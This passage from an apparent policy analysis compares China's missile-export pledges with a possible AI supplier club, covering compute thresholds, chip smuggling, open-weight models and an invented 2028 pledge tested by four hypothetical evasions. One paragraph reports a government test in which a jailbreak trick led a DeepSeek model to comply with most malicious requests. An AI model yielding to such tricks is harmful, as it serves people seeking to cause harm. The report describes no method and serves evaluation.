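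| Superintelligence agreement | Large training runs, with chips tracked | A coalition led by the US and China | Joint leader |

### The nuclear comparison and its critics

People who draw lessons for AI from older regimes usually choose the nuclear one and rarely mention missiles. Belfield's best argument for the nuclear comparison is that both fields have few suppliers. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A handful of suppliers can agree on restrictions more easily, and they leave fewer gaps for an outsider to fill. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models with less computing power or across many sites.

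AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the nuclear analogy, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology, that the analogy encourages false hopes of controlling the spread of models, and that it draws attention to weapons at the expense of economic uses. RAND argues that a nuclear-style structure may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor.

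Large clusters of advanced chips meet the last two of RAND's conditions fairly well, but a model that anyone can download meets neither. Belfield and AI Frontiers are therefore partly discussing different parts of the industry, and both could be right.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a problem that neither argument addresses. It responds to Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's proposal for joint US–China leadership of AI arms control. Under that proposal, Washington would have to persuade Beijing to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing controls aimed at China itself, which the article calls unlikely.

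### Where missiles and AI differ

#### China as target and supplier

In the 1990s the United States could punish China and bargain with it at the same time, because it imposed missile sanctions in response to particular exports. The chip controls are aimed at China's military and technological ambitions in general, so China could not have them lifted by canceling a sale.

COCOM, which restricted what China could buy, is a closer precedent in this respect than the MTCR. China never promised to observe COCOM's rules, and nobody would have expected it to.

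China is also a supplier, though its strengths are uneven. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 15 per cent, against about 75 per cent for the United States. But the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A club without China could therefore control most of the world's advanced chips but not the strongest freely available models.

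American policy also makes it harder to present an AI supplier club as a safety measure. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026), the US government's programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages bars Chinese companies from the consortia that supply them and excludes models that Chinese companies own. CSIS wants missile policy to move in the same direction, and argues that spreading American missiles and drones to chosen partners is part of the solution. Chinese officials have always said that supplier clubs protect their members' markets, and these export policies would give them more evidence for saying so about an AI club.

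#### Copies without shipments

Most of what outsiders know about China's missile exports comes from physical evidence, such as crates and ships. Transfers of software and models leave little such evidence. SIPRI notes that licensing authorities can hardly see these transfers and may need digital forensics to prove a violation.

Export controls also would not normally cover a general-purpose AI model that its developer has published. They generally exempt software and technology "in the public domain", and their catch-all provisions apply mainly to weapons of mass destruction and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo.

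The know-how that China passed to Pakistan was also hard to detect, and the missile pledges were least effective at restricting that kind of transfer. This is a bad sign for a pledge about AI models, because nearly everything of value in them is know-how.

#### Counting chips

Chips look more like missile parts. They are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so a registry like Belfield's is feasible. But customs officers already have trouble stopping chip smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, a range so wide that it suggests nobody has a reliable count.

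A user can also rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A club that wanted China to show restraint as a supplier would face the same problem in reverse, since a Chinese company could train a model for a foreign customer in a data centre in China and export only the model.

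#### What Washington could offer

In 2000 Washington offered satellite launches, which were not themselves missiles, as an incentive. The equivalent incentive now would be better chips, but the controls exist to withhold those chips, so offering them would defeat much of the controls' purpose.

China has bought few of the chips the United States does allow. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that orders were low because China was building its own. Bessent also thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. If that is right, Beijing is accepting worse hardware to be independent, and a modestly better American offer would probably get little from Beijing in return.

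China might be more willing to restrict AI exports than it was to restrict missile exports, because it has its own reasons to worry about AI. When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for coordination on AI safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Export controls on AI models and training data, which Chinese regulators have discussed with industry (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*), would be better evidence of that willingness than Xi's request. Their likely aim is to protect China's own technology, but China could later use the same licensing system to enforce a promise about dangerous models.

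#### No agreed threshold

The MTCR's limits of 500 kg and 300 km have lasted almost 40 years, even though governments have argued about how to apply them. AI has no comparable measure of danger. SIPRI adds that governments have not agreed which military uses of AI deserve especially strict control.

The usual substitute is the amount of computing used to train a model. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as the threshold that has emerged for extra scrutiny. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security put that threshold into export law with its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which required licences to export the weights of models trained above it, unless the developers had published the weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

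Washington has since controlled AI models without a fixed threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department invoked export-control law in a letter to Anthropic, and it later approved Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure (Mayer Brown (2026)). A state outside the club could promise to follow a published threshold, but it can hardly promise to follow decisions that one government makes by letter.

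Any computing threshold would also have to change as methods improve. China's missile pledge stayed tied to the 1987 Guidelines and was still of some use, but a fixed AI pledge could be obsolete within a few years.

### What China has promised about AI

China has made several promises about AI, though none of them restricts exports. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, at the first international AI safety summit. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that their developers bear a strong responsibility for safety. The declaration contains no requirements specific enough to judge whether a government has complied. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China did not sign the ministers' statement, which proposed working out thresholds for severe risks.

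On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, which makes it firmer than the missile promise that James Baker announced on China's behalf in 1991. No public evidence suggests that either side has broken it, but outsiders cannot inspect either country's nuclear command.

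The broader understanding reached in Shenzhen in 2026 is already less clear. In the same interview, Bessent said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second.

In September 2026, the United States and China said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). This agreement will be easier to judge, because Washington will know if a serious incident occurs and nobody in Beijing answers.

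Chinese companies have made more specific commitments. Zhipu AI was among the 16 developers that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. It missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments that cover safety teams and testing models for dangerous behaviour.

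Outside tests give only indirect evidence about these promises. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The US government has an interest in that result. A company can also test a model, find it unsafe and release it anyway, so the figure is better evidence of weak safeguards than of a broken promise.

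China favors handling AI through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. This fits its long-standing preference for universal bodies over supplier clubs.

### An invented pledge

The following example is invented. In 2028 a club of AI suppliers adopts a strong presumption of denial for exports of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and for equipment meant to train one. China does not join but pledges to "follow the club's rule". Four exports then test the pledge.

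#### A model just under the line

A Chinese company sells a foreign government a model with 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, trained on 35 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁵

The model is 16 per cent below the threshold, so selling it complies with the pledge. The buyer can then keep training it. With 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the buyer would add the missing 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 46 days.

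China's near-threshold missiles suggest that companies would design products like this, and that Beijing would defend them, correctly, as compliant. But the threshold would lose its meaning faster than the missile limits have, because the computing needed for a given ability can fall, while a 500 kg payload always weighs the same. If better methods halved the computing needed every year, by 2031 a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the limit, would match one that was at the limit in 2028.

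#### An older contract

In 2027, before the pledge, a state-owned Chinese company agreed to run a computing centre for a friendly government for five years and to keep it supplied with "the latest version" of a model. The version due in 2031 is well over the threshold and did not exist when the parties signed.

If an export were challenged, Beijing would probably say that the contract predated its pledge, as it did about missile components and again about the later reactors at Chashma. Members could prevent this argument only by getting a published list of exempt contracts, with quantities and final delivery dates, before they accepted the pledge.

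#### An unlisted input

A private firm in Shenzhen uses a model above the threshold to generate several million worked answers and sells them to a foreign laboratory. The laboratory trains a much smaller model on them, a technique called distillation, and gets much of the larger model's ability with far less computing.

The club's list covers models and equipment but not data. SIPRI explains that training data is not inherently enabling, so officials find it hard to judge when a dataset is close enough to a controlled item to need a licence. A catch-all control would help only if the laboratory was working on weapons. The sale would therefore be legal, like the sales of sodium perchlorate, and Chinese officials could truthfully say that they controlled everything on the list.

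Beijing's response would be most revealing after another government had given it the seller's name and described the data. China did not stop the perchlorate cargoes after receiving similar information. But a file would be much harder to stop than a ship, so its continued sale would be weaker evidence that Beijing had chosen to allow it.

#### An open release

A private Chinese developer publishes the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model trained on 80 trillion tokens. By the same formula, the training took 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, almost twice the limit. There is no buyer, contract or shipment, so China could argue that publishing is not exporting. The usual exemption for information in the public domain would support that argument.

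Everyone would know about the release within hours, an advantage over the secret deliveries to Pakistan, but a violation would be harder to prove. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters but can't tell from the weights how much text the developer trained it on. If the developer claimed 35 trillion tokens, outsiders might suspect the figure was false but couldn't prove it. The M-11's advertised range was easier to challenge because engineers could check it by calculation.

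No one could reverse the release, either. A protest made after missile deliveries have begun can still stop the next one, but a promise to publish no more models would not remove the copies people already have. The pledge would have to mention publication explicitly and take effect before release. That would hurt China, because free models are one of the main ways its companies win users abroad.
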